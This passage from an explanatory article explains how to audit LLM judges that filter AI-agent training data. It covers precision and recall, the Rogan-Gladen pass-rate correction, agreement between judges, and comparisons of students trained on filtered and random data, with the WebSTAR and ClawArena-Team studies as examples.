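| Human rejected | 11 | 37 | 48 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

Precision is 36 / 47, or 77 percent, up from 52 percent good steps before filtering. Recall is 36 / 52, or 69 percent, so the filter discards almost a third of the good steps. With so few labels, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, about 63 to 86 percent for precision and 56 to 80 percent for recall. The filter used for training was slightly stricter than the one in the table, because it excluded steps that scored exactly 5.

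He and colleagues report that o4-mini and the human grades agreed on 73 percent of steps, a kappa of only 0.46 after correcting for chance. They find no systematic bias that would undermine the filter, but they also say that o4-mini tended to penalise steps that explored a website without being wrong. The filter therefore systematically loses some of these steps, so the student may learn less about exploring.

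To choose a cutoff, they tested five, training a 7-billion-parameter student on 100,000 steps selected with each. The table shows the student's success rate on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

| Cutoff | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 40.2% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 62.7% |

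Every student trained on the same number of steps, so differences in dataset size can't explain these results. Raising the cutoff from 2 to 4 helped a great deal. The differences at cutoffs above 4 are too small to identify the best one, since the margin of error for a similar student was about 4 points. A high cutoff also requires the agent to make many more attempts to produce 100,000 steps that pass.

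### Correcting a pass rate

Developers also use a judge's pass rate to estimate how much of a dataset is good. In the WebSTAR sample, o4-mini passed 47 percent of steps, while people accepted 52 percent. If developers know the judge's error rates, they can use a formula to correct the estimate.

Sensitivity is another name for filter recall, and specificity is the share of bad candidates that the judge rejects. The pass rate combines the good candidates that the judge passes with the bad ones it fails to reject:

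pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. For WebSTAR, sensitivity is 36 / 52, or 0.692, and specificity is 37 / 48, or 0.771:

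(0.47 + 0.771 − 1) / (0.692 + 0.771 − 1) = 0.241 / 0.463 = 0.52

This has to match the human figure because all the inputs come from the same table. The formula becomes useful with a new batch. If o4-mini passed 60 percent of the new steps, the estimated true rate would be 80 percent.

Precision would also change, to 0.692 × 0.80 / 0.60, or 92 percent, because the new batch contains fewer bad steps for the judge to accept by mistake. A precision figure from one audit therefore doesn't apply to a batch of different quality, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

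The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If a new generator makes subtler mistakes, the judge will accept more of them, and the formula will count some of them as good candidates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using one set of human labels to correct the results of several models by default. Error rates may also differ by topic or length. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of a related method that allows them to vary between groups of outputs.

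Small samples cause a further problem, because dividing by 0.463 more than doubles any error in the numerator. Lee and colleagues estimate the variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀) / *m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁) / *m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

- *p* is the pass rate among the *n* candidates in the new batch.
- θ is the corrected rate.
- *q*₀ is the specificity, estimated from *m*₀ candidates that people labelled bad.
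- *q*₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from *m*₁ candidates that people labelled good.

Judging more candidates shrinks only the term that contains *n*. Suppose o4-mini passed 47 percent of a dataset so large that this term was almost zero. With an adjustment for small samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would still run from about 33 to 71 percent.

A wide interval at least reflects the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 200 human labels and 1,000 other candidates. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled out.

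The correction improves an estimate of quality but doesn't remove bad steps from the data. About 23 percent of the steps that o4-mini accepted would still be bad, and the formula can't identify which ones. Removing them requires a better judge, an additional check or human review.

### How much labelling a judge can save

The 100 human labels in WebSTAR give a better estimate without the correction. People accepted 52 of the 100 steps, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 62 percent, much narrower than the 33 to 71 percent with the correction.

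The correction is worth using instead of a direct human estimate only if the judge is fairly accurate. Lee and colleagues' results imply that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85 percent, even in the most favourable case, where half the candidates are good. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

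Another method combines the human labels with the judge's verdicts:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *w* × (pass rate in the whole dataset − pass rate in the sample)

The weight *w* depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones, and is about 0.46 for WebSTAR. If o4-mini passed 50 percent of the whole dataset but 47 percent of the sample, the sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate would rise from 52 to 53.4 percent.

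*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that this is close to the best that any unbiased method can do without information about individual prompts. A judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In WebSTAR, ρ is 0.46, which gives a factor of 1.27, so even with unlimited grades from o4-mini, 100 human labels would be worth at most about 127. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models from 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

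This method requires the labelled sample to be drawn at random from the dataset whose quality the developer is estimating. For a new batch without labels, the pass-rate correction is more suitable because it allows the share of good candidates to change.

### Agreement between judges

Developers sometimes check a judge against another model instead of against people. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for agents that delegate work to other agents and decide which tools and files each may use. GLM-5.2 produced 4,413 attempts at such tasks, then judged them and approved 2,871. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol agreed with 91 percent of GLM-5.2's decisions on a random sample of 100 attempts.

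The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that the filter doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. But the comparison includes no human labels, so it doesn't show how often either judge was right. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one is right, but when they agree, both may be wrong. Agreement of 91 percent therefore limits their average accuracy to 95.5 percent (91 plus half of the remaining 9) but doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If both were wrong about 20 of the 100 attempts, their average accuracy would be 75.5 percent.

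*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists reasons why models might agree on a wrong answer, including a shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb and a preference for one position among the options. A model can agree with itself for the same reasons.

Even high agreement with human labels can be misleading. If 95 of 100 candidates are good and a judge accepts everything, it agrees with the labels 95 percent of the time but catches none of the bad candidates, and its kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues evaluated 21 judges and concluded that raw agreement systematically overstates how well a judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

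Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it recommends three kinds of check:

- Score the same text several times, and treat large variation as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure corrected for chance.
- Use several judges, either by giving each a separate criterion or by having at least two models score the same text.

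Repeated scores aren't enough, because a judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. In WebSTAR, o4-mini graded 230 steps five times each with a typical standard deviation of only about half a point out of 10, yet it disagreed with people on 27 of 100 steps. Google also suggests that comparing two models can reveal when a judge is getting worse, without immediate human review. This works if only one of them changes, but it can't reveal an error they share.

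A panel of judges has the same weakness, since judges from different model families often make the same mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops several similar judges from outvoting a different one, but correlation alone can't show which is right.

A small number of human labels can reduce error more than extra judges can. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports using five human-labelled datasets to model and correct each judge's bias. The largest error in its estimates of model quality fell to 1.2 percent, half that of the best panel of 14 models.

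Panels can still be useful when false alarms are the main problem. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers, uses LLM judges to find unsafe or poor outputs. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6 percent of the flags were correct at first. The company then repeated judgements and flagged an output only when every run found a failure. It also chose a judge model for each check and softened the rubrics. After these changes, 49 percent of flags were correct.

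All 21 of MagicSchool's checks still caught every case in a set of invented, egregious failures, but this doesn't show how many milder failures they missed. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the panels. A training-data filter that rejects a candidate only when every run rejects it would keep more good candidates, but also more bad ones.

### Comparing trained students

An audit measures whether the filter's verdicts match human labels. The strongest test of whether the filter helps is to train student models on different selections from the same pool. For example, if a filter keeps 20,000 of 50,000 candidates, a developer could compare a student trained on those 20,000 with students trained on other selections from the 50,000.

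| Training set | Size | What a comparison with the filtered set measures |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 20,000 | – |
| Random | 20,000 | The effect of the filter's choices at equal size |
| Random, with the same mix of lengths as the filtered set | 20,000 | The effect of those choices apart from length |
| Unfiltered | 50,000 | Whether filtering beats using everything |

All the students should start from the same model and use the same training settings. Training each one several times shows how much the results vary by chance. The evaluation should not use the filtering judge, because a student may have learned that judge's preferences. Questions with known answers, human raters and real data are all better. A program can often check whether an agent completed its task.

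WebSTAR meets some of these conditions. A student trained on all 97,000 steps from successful attempts completed 29.9 percent of the WebVoyager tasks, while one trained only on the 46,000 steps that o4-mini accepted completed 39.6 percent. The filtered data also gave better results when He and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, so the filter's selection evidently helped.

GPT-4o decided whether the students had succeeded. It had also selected the successful attempts earlier, though it hadn't graded the individual steps, and it comes from the same company as o4-mini. That selection applied to both students, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. A greater concern is that the researchers repeatedly revised o4-mini's prompt to improve the students' later performance. If they measured that performance on the same benchmarks they used for the reported gain, the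 gain may be somewhat too high.

*From Procedures to Permissions* also compares the judge's selection with a random one on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark with its own measures of task completion and of how precisely an agent grants permissions. The student was a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Precision of tool permissions | Precision of file permissions |
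|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| Random selection | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% |
| Selected by the judge | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |

The judge's selection did better on all three measures. Random selection made the student less precise with permissions than it was before training, probably because some of the attempts granted access that the task didn't need. This comparison is much stronger evidence for the filter than the 91 percent agreement between judges, although GLM-5.2's error rate is still unknown. It doesn't include a student trained on all 4,413 attempts, so it doesn't show whether the unfiltered set's larger size would have made up for its errors.
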